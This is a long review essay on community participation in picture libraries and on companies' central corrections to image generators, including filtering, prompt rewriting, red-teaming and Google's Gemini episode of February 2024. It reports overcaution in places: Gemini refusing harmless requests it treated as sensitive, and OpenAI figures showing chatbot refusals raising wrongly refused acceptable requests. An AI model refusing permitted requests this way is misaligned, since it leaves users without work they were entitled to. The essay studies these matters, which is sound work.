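The Short Stature Society's library includes a prompt for a secondary school girl giving a class presentation from a stepping stool. The society's lead rated one generated classroom picture of this kind "bad". She thought it showed the blackboard well, but the person of short stature looked to her like "a child wearing a uniform" among students of average height. She also considered the stool unsafe because someone standing on it could "easily and quickly drop down and get some injuries". The stools she and other members use fold up and have a second step, which makes a fall less likely.

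An ordinary check could easily have missed the problem with the stool, since the picture included one and nothing about it was insulting. Viewers would notice the problem only if they thought about climbing onto the stool. The lead's objection also included a description of what to draw instead, which complaints about stereotypes often lack.

However, much of this explanation is missing from the data. Her rating is a single number, so it does not distinguish the childlike figure from the dangerous stool, and comments were optional. The labelled boxes could have recorded what a suitable stool looks like, but the leads labelled footstools in some photographs and overlooked them in others.

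The blind trust's lead wanted to see learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, and sighted classmates working alongside them. He would give a high score to a respectful picture like this, set in a convincing Kenyan classroom, even if the Brailler, a machine for writing Braille, was drawn imperfectly. A checklist of correct equipment would not capture this, so Thieme and colleagues asked for one overall judgement of each picture. The drawback is that anyone who later uses the scores has to work out the reasons behind them.

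### Disagreements about what to show

The blind trust held a day-long workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, mostly younger adults with formal jobs in Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but recognised that leaving such pictures out would marginalise rural people, none of whom were at the workshop. The lead did not want the city group to settle the question alone. He proposed consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued, because "a broad compromise is much better" than declaring one side right.

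He then discovered a mistake of his own while visiting rural areas. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm, but quite the opposite," he said afterwards. He had met many blind farmers, and he added farming as a sub-theme, with 13 photographs. This is some of the best evidence for the method. An organisation that works with blind people every day had a false belief about them, and collecting photographs exposed it because the lead had to go and find people to photograph. Further discussion in Nairobi might never have done so.

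The three organisations also meant different things by "diversity". For the blind trust, it meant the range from low vision to total blindness, and life in both town and country. The Short Stature Society's lead thought of Kenya's 42 tribes, with their own languages, clothing and cultural objects. Little People of America wanted a range of ages, races, families and types of dwarfism. There are about 400 types, and a library holds about as many photographs, so the organisation's lead had to decide how much space to give to the rarer types.

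All three chose work as a theme, but they imagined it differently. The American lead wanted to show people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs, including remote work. The Short Stature Society's lead emphasised leaders, such as a politician, alongside bartenders and tea pickers. The blind trust's magazine featured a blind DJ and a photographer. The American organisation prioritised family, friendship and celebration, while both Kenyan organisations prioritised education. The Kenyan society's lead also preferred the term "people of short stature", and the American lead "people with dwarfism". One worldwide standard for depicting dwarfism would have hidden these differences.

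The American lead also had to consider whether a good picture shows life as it is or as it should be. People of average height often gawk at people with dwarfism, which she called separation staring. She was open to a generator drawing a world in which nobody stares, but said she would "still feel validated" if some pictures included the staring, because it was part of her community's history and things were "not yet perfect".

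Other choices are harder to reconcile with that view. Nicholas Kalovwe, a project officer at the blind trust, told Microsoft that the trust's pictures show well-dressed businesspeople, farmers and athletes instead of beggars on street corners. This corrects a stereotype, but blind people who do beg are also part of the community, and a generator trained only on flattering pictures could leave them out. A positive collection can also create a new stereotype. Thieme and colleagues list the disabled superhero who overcomes impossible barriers as a familiar media distortion, and a library full of medal winners would come close to that. Pictures of farmers, tea pickers and shopkeepers offer some protection against this.

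### Who speaks for the community

Thieme and colleagues chose advocacy organisations to represent communities because the organisations have a definite membership and established ways of settling disagreements. They did not want to assume that all blind people share an identity. Staff who speak the local languages can also reach people whom a researcher in Cambridge would miss, such as blind farmers. The usual alternative, hiring anonymous raters online, leaves it unclear whose views the data represents.

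The leads had very different ideas of whom to consult, however.

| Organisation | People consulted about the themes | Who was missing | Later change to the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | 16 people with vision impairments from Nairobi | Rural members, younger children and students | High |
| Short Stature Society of Kenya | 57 people of short stature, aged 21 to 61, from several regions | Elderly members | Medium |
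| Little People of America | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | The LGBTQ sub-community, the inclusion director and the young adults' coordinator | Low |

The Short Stature Society heard from nearly a tenth of its members, while Little People of America heard from about a quarter of one percent, all of whom held office. Little People of America's themes changed the least of the three. Three cases cannot show why, but its board members may well have already agreed on how their organisation should present itself. An organisation's approval of a library therefore does not mean that its members approve of it.

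The blind trust's workshop included no students, although the trust exists to help children and young adults. The lead partly made up for this later. *Measuring Preferred Representation* reports that he travelled to urban and rural schools and colleges and consulted more than 50 community members while producing and reviewing the photographs. The paper defends the use of a single rater on these grounds, arguing that a lead earns the authority to judge pictures for the community by first building agreement about what it wants.

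That is a good reason to trust the lead more than a stranger, but one person's ratings still don't show what the members think. When the blind trust's lead rescored some of the pictures six months later, he lowered several ratings after noticing details such as a blindfold or a wrongly drawn guide dog. The researchers plausibly attribute this to his having become more observant, but a second rater from the trust might have spotted the blindfold the first time.

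Organisations also have their own interests. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa describes itself as a charitable trust that provides digital devices and trains teachers to use them. Its lead, whose job includes testing such devices, made assistive technology one of his central themes, and nearly all the education photographs he chose showed devices in use. Blind learners in Kenya may well want the same emphasis, but their wishes cannot be separated from the trust's mission in this study.

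The question is more pressing when a company organises the community. Microsoft has extended the method to people with limb differences through Ottobock, a German manufacturer of prostheses. *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, describes how amputees select and annotate the pictures. Andreas Onea, a Paralympic swimmer and television presenter who lost an arm as a child, leads one of the two groups. Martin Böhm, an Ottobock executive, insists that neither company decides how AI should represent amputees. But Ottobock benefits commercially from pictures of people wearing prostheses, and not every amputee wears one. A membership organisation without a product to sell would not have that conflict of interest.

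### How far the process avoided harm

All three leads brought up bad depictions without prompting, and explained what was good by contrasting it with a stereotype or a bad experience. The Short Stature Society's lead, for example, chose a photograph of three footballers because it challenged the idea that dwarfism limits athletic ability. Thieme and colleagues concluded that a project should let participants choose when and how to discuss negative examples, rather than try to keep them out. This is a more modest position than avoiding harm altogether, and their evidence supports it better. It also lets people examine a generator's failures if they want to.

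The leads did not have that choice when they rated generated pictures, because the researchers had removed the worst ones. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation*, disability experts took out pictures that were sexual or violent, showed malformed bodies, erased the disability entirely or made demeaning associations, such as drawing a person with dwarfism as an elf. If a prompt produced an offensive picture, the team ran the prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable one.

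This spared the leads some distress, but it made the generators look better than they were, so the ratings cannot show how often a user would get an offensive picture. It also meant that people outside the three organisations decided what counted as clearly offensive, in a project meant to leave such judgements to the communities. The filter was also supposed to remove pictures that made people with dwarfism look like children, but the leads still found a few. The classroom picture with the stool had a similar fault, which the experts had either missed or considered too mild to remove.

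Microsoft also decided what form the communities' answers would take. The library needed themes of similar size because a model can learn too much from whatever appears most often in its training data, but real communities do not divide up so evenly. The blind trust found only seven photographs for its sub-theme on the digital economy, and work needed more pictures than graduation did. The researchers relaxed the rules, and Little People of America used three themes instead of five, but the leads still found the balancing slow and mentally tiring. The first instructions for the boxes also confused the leads, who were unsure what information AI needed. They labelled things like wall clocks until the researchers asked specifically for people, animals and objects that mattered to the community.

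Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their own structures influenced how the communities defined themselves. The leads' methods of collecting photographs also had an effect, since donations brought in more individual portraits and visits produced more group pictures. The organisations were largely free to choose the content, but they worked within a format that Microsoft had designed for training and testing models.

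### What the study changed

By the end, each organisation had criteria for good depiction, about 400 annotated photographs and a set of ratings. These are changes at levels 2 and 3 of the six-level scale. The researchers did not alter an image generator, and they left it to future work to determine how best to use the libraries to improve one. The study therefore does not show that a generator would learn to draw the right kind of stool, even if a library contains it.

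The study also did not compare its process with one that began from harm. The evidence that people prefer the positive approach comes mainly from the three leads, who enjoyed the work and took pride in their collections. Each rated their satisfaction with how the library represented their community four out of five, and the American lead called having a say "truly a life changing opportunity". Their enthusiasm matters, but they were answering researchers from the company that paid their organisations. They also wanted to add more children, elderly people, families and rarer types of disability.

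The approach is slow compared with the 14 interviews behind harm-aware design, in which people spotted serious faults within an hour. Covering the ten types of disability in Microsoft's review for just 50 countries would take 500 libraries, each requiring about 39 days of a lead's time. But a photograph of a blind shopkeeper can be used to test or train any later model, whereas a complaint about Stable Diffusion 3.5 may not apply to its successor.

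Yet a library built without considering the generators' faults may supply pictures of things they already draw well. Thieme and colleagues concede that knowing a model's particular errors could help communities choose photographs to correct them. Microsoft's own project benefited from such knowledge, since the review of 662 prompts had identified the groups that its generator depicted worst. A developer can search for faults to learn where help is needed, then use a library to learn what the pictures should look like.

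Such descriptions can also be useful without retraining the generator. Mack, Jiang and colleagues designed interfaces where users judge generated pictures while seeing disability communities' own ideals of good depiction, and ran an online experiment with 103 people. *Measuring Preferred Representation* describes using the leads' ratings to train an automatic judge that filters out poor pictures.

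Microsoft has continued the work as *Project Volano*, whose website invites more organisations to register interest. For now, selected organisations use the library tool under controlled conditions, and they own the libraries they make. The two Ottobock libraries, which contain material from more than 60 people, went online in July 2026 for any AI company to use. Zerfass writes that the pictures "will then be used to train AI models", but names no model that has been trained on them.

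## The case that communities need control and not only a hearing

A community that builds a picture library decides what a good picture of its members looks like, but the company that trains the generator still decides whether to use the library, what else to train on, what to charge and when to replace the model. Some researchers argue that participation on these terms mainly serves the company, and that communities need power over such decisions. Others reach a similar view by considering the case of artists, whose work developers have used as training data without asking.

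### Participation that serves the developer

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its decisions look legitimate. They had seen it in international development, where agencies manufactured the consent of local communities, and in urban design, where consultations often lent authority to unjust plans.

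"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes three kinds of participation. "Participation as work" is the data and labour that people supply, often unpaid and without knowing it. For example, ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of modern image recognition, contains millions of pictures taken by hundreds of thousands of people and labelled by online workers. "Participation as consultation" covers short projects, such as a workshop, after which the designers carry on alone. "Participation as justice" is a long partnership that benefits both sides.

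Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, would not count the ImageNet photographers as participants. "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating," they write. By this definition, a company cannot describe collecting pictures from the web as public involvement. Treating the supply of data as work is also useful, because the people who supply it can then ask for the chance to consent, a way to opt out, and pay, as Sloane and colleagues recommend.

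Sloane and colleagues' main argument is that consultation does not get cheaper as a product spreads to new places, because what people say in one place may not hold in another. The Kenyan and American organisations for people with dwarfism, for example, wanted different pictures. Technology companies expect revenue to grow faster than costs as they expand, so a company has a reason to consult people early, while it is still shaping the product, and then sell the result in places where it has consulted nobody. This explains why companies would underinvest in participation, but it does not show that they must. Sloane and colleagues say that a company could budget for new rounds of participation as its product spreads, though they doubt that products built for profit can ever be truly just.

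Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, trace the problem of participation without control further back. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement, while the population still had to obey colonial rules. The same complaint appears on a French poster from May 1968, which conjugates "to participate" starting with "I participate" but ends with "they profit".

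Their main example from AI is a project run by its participants, more than 400 people from over 20 countries who organised online to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, collected the language data and produced 46 benchmarks, or standard tests, for translation. Although they controlled the project from start to finish, they had no control over what others did with the results. A company with more data and computing power could use them to build a product and give the speakers nothing. A picture library that anyone can download carries the same risk.

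In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder to analyse recent research and found that most of it informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. Many papers did not make clear how much power participants had, which makes participation-washing difficult to detect. In *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, two interviewees raised participation-washing as a possible obstacle, and two said that companies often assemble subject experts instead of laypeople.

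People without ownership can still influence a design. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes WeBuildAI, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for allocating donations. In a test on past data, the algorithm gave organisations in areas with more poverty and less access to food higher priority than human staff had. This is good evidence that outsiders' views can improve a design, as they did in Denver. But critics object that such results depend on the organiser's goodwill, and a list of successful consultations does not answer that objection.

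### Who gains from a better picture

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Who benefits from “inclusion” in Generative AI?*, apply this criticism to image generators. They imagine Thuy, an activist in Vietnam who works to preserve the country's culture. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts so that its generator will depict Vietnam more accurately. She gets no control over the data or the model. The case is fictional, but the authors based it on their own experience of research with communities. Their argument has five premises:

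1. Taking part has a cost. People give time and expertise, and many projects also expose them to demeaning pictures. Thuy's single payment brings her no share of later income.
2. The company controls the result. It decides what to charge and who may use the model. Researchers also cannot promise that Thuy's labels will improve the pictures, because they do not yet fully understand how to improve depictions of marginalised groups.
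3. Thuy may be unable to use the improved model. Her community could face a paywall, poor internet access or an interface that disabled people cannot operate.
4. Other people's use of the model may not help her either. An advertising agency could show better pictures of Vietnamese people to millions of viewers, but media scholars have found that visibility alone does not improve a group's material circumstances.
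5. Better pictures can do harm. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate Vietnamese scenes may stop paying Vietnamese advisers. Other users could make convincing fakes or sexual images. The company could restrict such uses, but that might reduce its profits.

Whether people benefit from a model they helped to improve depends largely on decisions that others make.

Only some of the premises support the demand for control. The second and fifth support ownership well, because a Vietnamese association that owned the model could lower the price, license the data and forbid some uses. But ownership would not give Thuy a better internet connection or turn visibility into political power. The paywall matters less for a free model such as Stable Diffusion, but misuse is a greater concern because nobody can recall the copies.

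The argument also gives little weight to the simpler benefit of decent pictures. The Venezuelan woman in the Stable Diffusion interviews would have gained something from them even if she never used the generator again or earned any money from it. Dalal and colleagues do not oppose participation, but they want researchers to tell participants honestly what the promised benefits depend on, and to look for arrangements that give communities more than a single payment. The disability organisations that worked with Thieme and colleagues already have better terms than Thuy because they own their libraries.

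### Art that belongs to more than one person

Copyright usually treats a picture as the property of the person who made it. Safir, Tahsin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collective Agency in Art-making* that this does not fit much of the art they studied in Bangladesh. Between March and December 2024, they held three workshops with 26 art and architecture students, architects and designers, and two focus groups with five rickshaw painters. They also interviewed 14 artists who make henna designs or alpana, the patterns that Bengalis paint on floors, walls and streets for festivals.

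Their central concept is collective agency, a group's capacity to work towards shared goals, often against those who hold power over it. They found it in how artists draw on a shared culture, make things together and recognise each other's skill. Sumaiya (all the participants' names are pseudonyms) is an alpana artist who needs homeowners' permission to paint on their property. Neighbours join in, and if the design covers a street, volunteers redirect the traffic. Rickshaw painters learn from one master over many years, and the master decides when a pupil has become an artist. A henna artist may decorate a bride for free if she is a cousin.

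Architecture students complained that image generators produced trees with foreign-looking leaves and houses that didn't feel like home. Rickshaw painters said that a generator might copy the look of their work but not its layers of paint or the changes they make when a material runs out. Jamal, a junior painter, objected to people uploading his work to AI systems: "If you want original work, commission us for it. Why steal?"

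If families pass down a design, neighbours add to it and clients change it, no single artist can properly consent to its use in training. Safir and colleagues therefore propose that developers obtain a community's informed consent before they add traditional art to a dataset. The community would approve the rules for managing the data and share in recognition and payment. The researchers also suggest changes to the tools, such as a slider that limits how far a generator blends one style with another, and a shared canvas that records each person's contribution. Their abstract mentions collective bargaining, but they do not explain who would bargain, with whom or over what. They did not test any of the proposals.

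Collective consent also requires deciding who belongs to the community, and the study shows how hard that is. Maliha, a henna artist, follows artists from Africa, India and the Middle East on Instagram and adapts their ideas. When an Indian design includes goddesses, she changes it to suit her Muslim clients. If borrowing from a tradition requires that tradition's permission, Maliha would seem to need it too. One could reply that a company copies on a far larger scale and gives nothing back, but Safir and colleagues do not say which kinds of borrowing would need permission. Jamal's complaint sounds like a demand for paid commissions, which individual contracts could meet without any theory of collective ownership.

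The researchers did not pay the artists because they judged, from long experience, that payment is often inappropriate in Bangladesh. Microsoft and Google programmes helped fund the research, so Dalal and colleagues' question about who benefits applies here too.

Artists who already use generators can want a different kind of control. In late 2022, 15 artists from ten countries discussed the tools in online workshops. They treated the generator as an artistic medium and valued its glitches. They thought engineers damaged the medium by removing its faults, and companies harmed creative work by restricting what the generator could produce. To reduce harm, they wanted developers to be open about a model's limits, give artists more control over its settings, and share responsibility with artists and moderators. They also wanted artists to have a real choice about whether their pictures became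 training data, a concern they shared with the Bangladeshi painters.

The organisers had recruited mainly through Google Arts and Culture and accepted only artists who had used a generator in their work, so they did not hear from artists who reject the technology. One participant wanted to be able to switch off every safeguard. That may be a reasonable request from an artist making a critical work about sexism, but it could expose the women whom Stable Diffusion sexualised to more of the pictures they objected to. Anyone demanding community control therefore has to specify whether the community is the people who make pictures, the people whose art the model was trained on or the people in the pictures.

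### How control could work

Most proposals start with data, because developers need it and communities have some of it. One option is a data trust, an organisation that holds data on behalf of a community and decides who may use it. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that such trusts could govern training data, consent and the sharing of benefits. Rickshaw painters, for example, could deposit photographs of their work, and trustees could offer a developer access for a fee and appoint an auditor to check that the developer kept to the terms. MID-Space is the closest to image generation of the nine participatory projects that Mushkani and colleagues review. It involved marginalised groups in annotating visualisations for urban planning, and the review credits it with incorporating local perspectives. MID-Space gave participants influence over data, but not the legal authority that trustees would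 have.

A licence sets conditions on the use of data or a model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit in New Zealand, gives access to its language data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only as contributors have consented, and pass any benefits back to Māori people. The Licensing African Datasets project is exploring terms under which users in rich countries might pay or face tighter restrictions. A licence for pictures could similarly forbid impersonation or require royalties. However, a licence is useful only if a developer needs permission and the owner can discover a breach, which is hard when companies do not name their training collections.

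Some projects offer lasting credit instead. Dalal and colleagues point to groups that name community contributors as authors on research papers, including the group behind World Wide Dishes, a collection of data on food from different regions. Authorship gives contributors recognition that can help their careers, but no power over how others use the data.

Indigenous data governance goes further by applying a people's own rules to information about them. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. Birhane and colleagues report that the speakers then had to prevent companies from obtaining the recordings, and drew up protocols for controlling their data. Te Hiku Media later developed its own data platform and transcription models. This is a strong example of community control because it led to working technology as well as a statement of rights.

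In some Indigenous communities, a person's relationship to a cultural object determines whether they may see or share it. A museum can keep such an object in a locked room, but a generator trained on a photograph of it may produce something similar for anyone who asks. Dalal and colleagues advise that, before a community agrees to take part, researchers explain how far access can be restricted.

Collective bargaining would let contributors negotiate as a group, as trade union members do. Instead of striking, they could withhold, redirect or spoil their data. Dalal and colleagues take this idea, known as data leverage, from Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, and suggest basing contributors' pay partly on what a developer would spend to avoid such disruption.

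A community's leverage depends on how easily the developer can replace its data. If 10,000 artists each withdrew 100 pictures from a collection of 6 billion, the collection would lose one picture in 6,000, and most users probably wouldn't notice. Rickshaw painters may account for a much larger share of the pictures of rickshaw art, but a company that earns little from such pictures could accept the loss. Communities have more leverage when a developer needs something new from them, such as ratings or the blind trust lead's explanation of why a shopkeeper's tidy shelves matter. The developer can't collect that explanation from the web if nobody has written it down.

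A community can also refuse to take part at all, which Birhane and colleagues count as a form of participation. One reason to refuse, given in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), is that including marginalised groups without their consent can expose them to surveillance and exploitation. Dalal and colleagues describe queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning tools imitated gay speakers poorly but decided not to improve the tools, because others could use better clones to monitor or mock gay people.

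Refusal works less well against a bad image generator than against a voice tool. A voice tool that cannot imitate gay speakers at least leaves them alone, but a generator with few good pictures of a group still produces pictures of it when users ask, based on whatever outsiders have photographed. If Indigenous people in Bangladesh withhold their photographs, the woman who found nobody like her among 50 pictures will probably find nobody next time either. Refusal can therefore protect a group from convincing fakes while prolonging its erasure or the stereotypes about it. A developer could block all requests for pictures of the group, which would stop the stereotypes but complete the erasure.

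### The problem of the popular model

The Māori project needed 300 hours of recordings, which a determined community could produce in ten days, whereas image generators learn from billions of pictures. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, support democratic control of AI, but they concede that training the largest general-purpose models involves "barriers of capital and scale that no community-based process can realistically overcome". They concentrate instead on systems built on top of such models, for example by fine-tuning. They also cite *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) for the idea of a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much control communities can have over the underlying model.

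A community could take a free model, fine-tune it on its own pictures and decide who may use the new version. Dalal and colleagues favour small models that communities own, but acknowledge that many communities lack the data, money and computing power for them. A separate model would also only partly solve the problem of representational harm. Even if an Egyptian association ran an excellent generator, a teacher in Ohio who asked a popular chatbot for "a person from Egypt" would still get an image based on what its developer's model had learned. Depictions from the most popular products do the most to form outsiders' ideas of a group, and communities have the least power over those products.

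Control also brings running costs. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five researchers who had worked on participatory AI projects. Three said the algorithms they had made for non-profit partners were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the partner had changed how it collected data. One interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems. These were not image generators, but a community that owned one would also have to pay for servers, repairs and updates after the research grant ended.

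### Who would hold the power

Kim and colleagues also examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Most projects recruited either the system's intended users or people who create and label data. Researchers usually contacted participants first, most often through organisations. Recruiting this way for an image generator could easily miss people who appear in its pictures but never use it.

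All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks, and one said that "a lot of it is vibes". Reaching people outside those networks was difficult. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without securing a single partnership. Another interviewee left out a group of people the system affected because obstacles such as ethics approval could have added years to the study. Groups may also distrust researchers because of what the researchers' universities have done in the past. Kim and colleagues admit a similar bias in their own study, because they chose interviewees they already knew of.

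Birhane and colleagues warn that the people participatory projects miss are typically the worst off, including those who cannot read well, have no spare time or do not know the right people. They add that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

Representation matters more once participants have control, because a developer can ignore bad advice from an unrepresentative workshop but must follow a binding decision by unrepresentative trustees. If the blind trust's first workshop in Nairobi had had the final say on themes, blind farmers might never have appeared in its library. Colonial rule through chiefs was an extreme version of the same problem, since the chiefs' authority helped to control the people they supposedly represented. Elections and reserved seats for rural members could make a community's trustees more accountable, but would also make the process slower and more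 expensive.

Mushkani and colleagues argue that everyone affected by AI systems should have a right to help shape and govern them, instead of depending on a developer's invitation. They base this "right to AI" on the work of Henri Lefebvre, the French philosopher who argued in 1968 that residents have a right to shape their city. Existing proposals, such as a right to an explanation, let people question individual AI decisions. The right to AI would also let them help decide a system's aims, data and acceptable risks.

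Mushkani and colleagues describe four tiers of control. In the lowest, people are only consumers. In the second, companies take some account of public feedback. In the third, governments set binding rules, and in the highest, citizens govern AI through bodies such as assemblies and data trusts. The order is debatable, because a government that wants to hide a minority could be worse for that minority's depiction than a company that listens to complaints. Mushkani and colleagues recognise that governments may have their own agendas.

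They also respond to critics who say that bodies made up of citizens may lack expertise, split regulation into conflicting local rules or amplify local prejudice. In their view, communities could set the goals while specialists handled technical details, national rules could keep standards consistent, and mediation could limit prejudice. The answer on expertise is convincing for image generators, since people can judge whether a picture of a classroom looks right without understanding diffusion. The answer on prejudice is weaker, because an Indian assembly with a high-caste majority might see nothing wrong with a generator that equates being Indian with being high-caste. Mediation would not help Dalits much if the majority could always outvote them.

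Minorities would need rights that the rest of their community could not override, and such rights normally come from law. Birhane and colleagues make the related argument that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic institutions. Mushkani and colleagues present the right they propose as an addition to regulation and leave open who would pay for it.

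## The case for correcting image generators centrally and after release

The companies that run popular image generators mostly decide for themselves which depictions are wrong, a power that advocates of community control want them to share. They also make many of their corrections after release. There are strong practical reasons for this, though advocates of harm-aware design object to it.

Many faults appear only in use, because users think of requests that no designer would. OpenAI opened its generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, and by 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). By comparison, the 14 people in the Stable Diffusion interviews looked at about 100 images each.

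A central correction also reaches everyone quickly when the model runs on the company's own servers. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google expected to move all users of its picture tool to a new model within three days. Stability AI could not do the same for Stable Diffusion because many people run their own copies.

Finally, one model serves far more communities than its developer could work with. Disability alone would require hundreds of picture libraries, and caste, religion and language would add more. Participation also favours groups that have an organisation to speak for them. A general rule, such as varying the people in a picture when the user hasn't described them, can help groups that have no such organisation and no contact with the developer.

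### How the corrections work

Developers make some central corrections before training by removing pictures that software labels sexual or violent. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed about 5 percent of the training data, including many harmless pictures. OpenAI accepted the loss because it found it easier to add to what a model has learned than to remove something from it.

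OpenAI found that, as a side effect, the filter had "created or amplified" the model's biases towards certain demographics, and gave the request "a ceo" as an example. To see how this can happen, suppose a collection has 700 pictures of male chief executives and 300 of female ones, and the filter wrongly discards 5 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. That leaves 665 men and 210 women, so the women's share falls from 30 to 24 percent. The developer could restore it by giving each remaining picture of a woman about 1.36 times the weight in training.

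OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one, and left the bias in the original data for later work. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for the next model and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the broad ones had removed so many pictures of women.

Other corrections leave the trained model alone and change the request. OpenAI and Google have not published the exact wording of their rewriting rules, so the added words in this example are invented:

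1. A user types "a portrait of a firefighter".
2. A program detects that the request describes a person but gives no gender or ethnicity.
3. The program picks a description from a list and adds it, which makes the request "a portrait of a firefighter, a South Asian woman".
4. The generator draws the longer request, and the user, who may never see the added words, gets a picture of a South Asian woman in a helmet.

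If the generator on its own drew men for 95 of every 100 such requests, and the program added "woman" half the time and "man" the other half, the pictures would show about 50 women instead of five. A developer could write and release such a rule in a day. But "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention gender or ethnicity either, so the program would alter that request unless someone had thought to add an exception.

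Rewriting prompts also cannot make a model draw something it is unable to draw. Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept putting Indian women in sarees when users asked for Western clothes, and a program that added the same words to the prompt would have had the same result.

A developer can also steer a diffusion model away from a concept while it draws. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise, one for the user's request c and one for the unwanted concept u. The program then uses

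$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, u)]$$

where s is a strength greater than 1. Suppose that for one point in the picture the estimate is 0.8 for "a person from Egypt" and 0.5 for "pyramid". With s = 2, the program uses 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is further from the pyramid estimate than the request alone would have been. Where the two estimates agree, nothing changes. A developer who steered every request this way would spoil pictures for users who wanted the pyramids at Giza, and would still not have told the model what else to draw. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists this method among the safeguards in its 2026 documents on image models.

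Stricter blocking of forbidden pictures can also mean refusing more acceptable requests, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows. When testers tried to provoke forbidden pictures, the system produced them 4.5 percent of the time with automatic checks of requests and pictures alone. Letting the chatbot refuse requests as well cut this to 2.9 percent but raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. In a test with prompts closer to ordinary use, the system wrongly refused fewer than one in a hundred.

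Newer systems can also replace a bad request with a harmless one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which the model learns to do this. Before any blocking, this mode produced forbidden pictures for 6.7 percent of requests designed to break the rules, compared with 22.0 percent in the standard mode. After blocking, the two modes were almost equally safe.

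Companies hire red-teamers to find faults. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used its own network of outside testers and people supplied by Scale AI, a data company. It turned thousands of their attempts into automatic tests that it could rerun after every change. A tester therefore has to find a fault only once, which is an advantage over collecting complaints in interviews.

User reports work more slowly. A user flags a picture, staff decide whether it is a fault or a matter of taste, and engineers change a filter, a rule or the training. The reports are free and cover requests that no tester tried, but they come only from people who see the pictures, which leaves out some of the people depicted.

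### DALL·E 2 and the firefighter

In one of the first well-known corrections of this kind, OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* gives the date as 18 July 2022. The technique worked "at the system level" whenever a request described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. Early users had flagged biased pictures, and OpenAI said their reports had helped it design and evaluate the change.

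OpenAI did not explain what the system did to a request, but some users thought it was changing their prompts. A forum discussion from the day of the announcement, listed beneath vasyl's *AI Bias and Safety* (2024), is titled "OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse". In another discussion listed there, from January 2024, a user asks why the rewriting of requests for DALL·E 3 was "overly focused on ethnicity".

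In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave no starting figure. If it was comparing percentages, at most about 8 percent of users called the earlier pictures diverse, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100 percent. The earlier pictures must then have been very uniform, but the later share could be anything from a small minority to nearly everyone. The evaluation recorded whether users noticed diversity, and the people shown might have had other complaints.

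The episode is still a strong example of central correction. About three months after the first outsiders got access, OpenAI changed the pictures all of them received, apparently without retraining the model.

By 2025 OpenAI had stopped citing the world's population as its standard. It wrote that its choices might not match the demographics of any particular region, and that it eventually wanted images to depend more on where the user lived.

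### Gemini in February 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini showed how a central correction can go wrong. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president explained that the company had launched Gemini's image generator three weeks earlier, using a model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned it to avoid known problems, including violent and sexual pictures, and wanted users who asked for football players to see a range of people.

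Users soon found that Gemini was depicting a diverse range of people where it didn't fit. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. The pictures went viral, and Google suspended all image generation of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan gave two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. He did not say whether Google had altered users' requests, the model or both. He promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before Google turned it back on, but warned that it would still make mistakes.

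The repair took much longer than the suspension, which took days. Google published the technical report on its next model, *Imagen 3* (2024), in August, and by then its red-teamers were looking for historical inaccuracies as well as harmful stereotypes. A separate team tested requests for groups defined by history or culture and found that the model "matched user expected behavior". The report gives no figures for that test.

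Google could have avoided the worst of this without consulting any community. A tester who typed "German soldier, 1943" would have found the problem in a minute. The episode therefore supports testing corrections before release, which supporters of both central correction and harm-aware design can accept. It is weaker evidence for community participation, because noticing the mistake required no knowledge that only members of a community have.

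### What the companies measure

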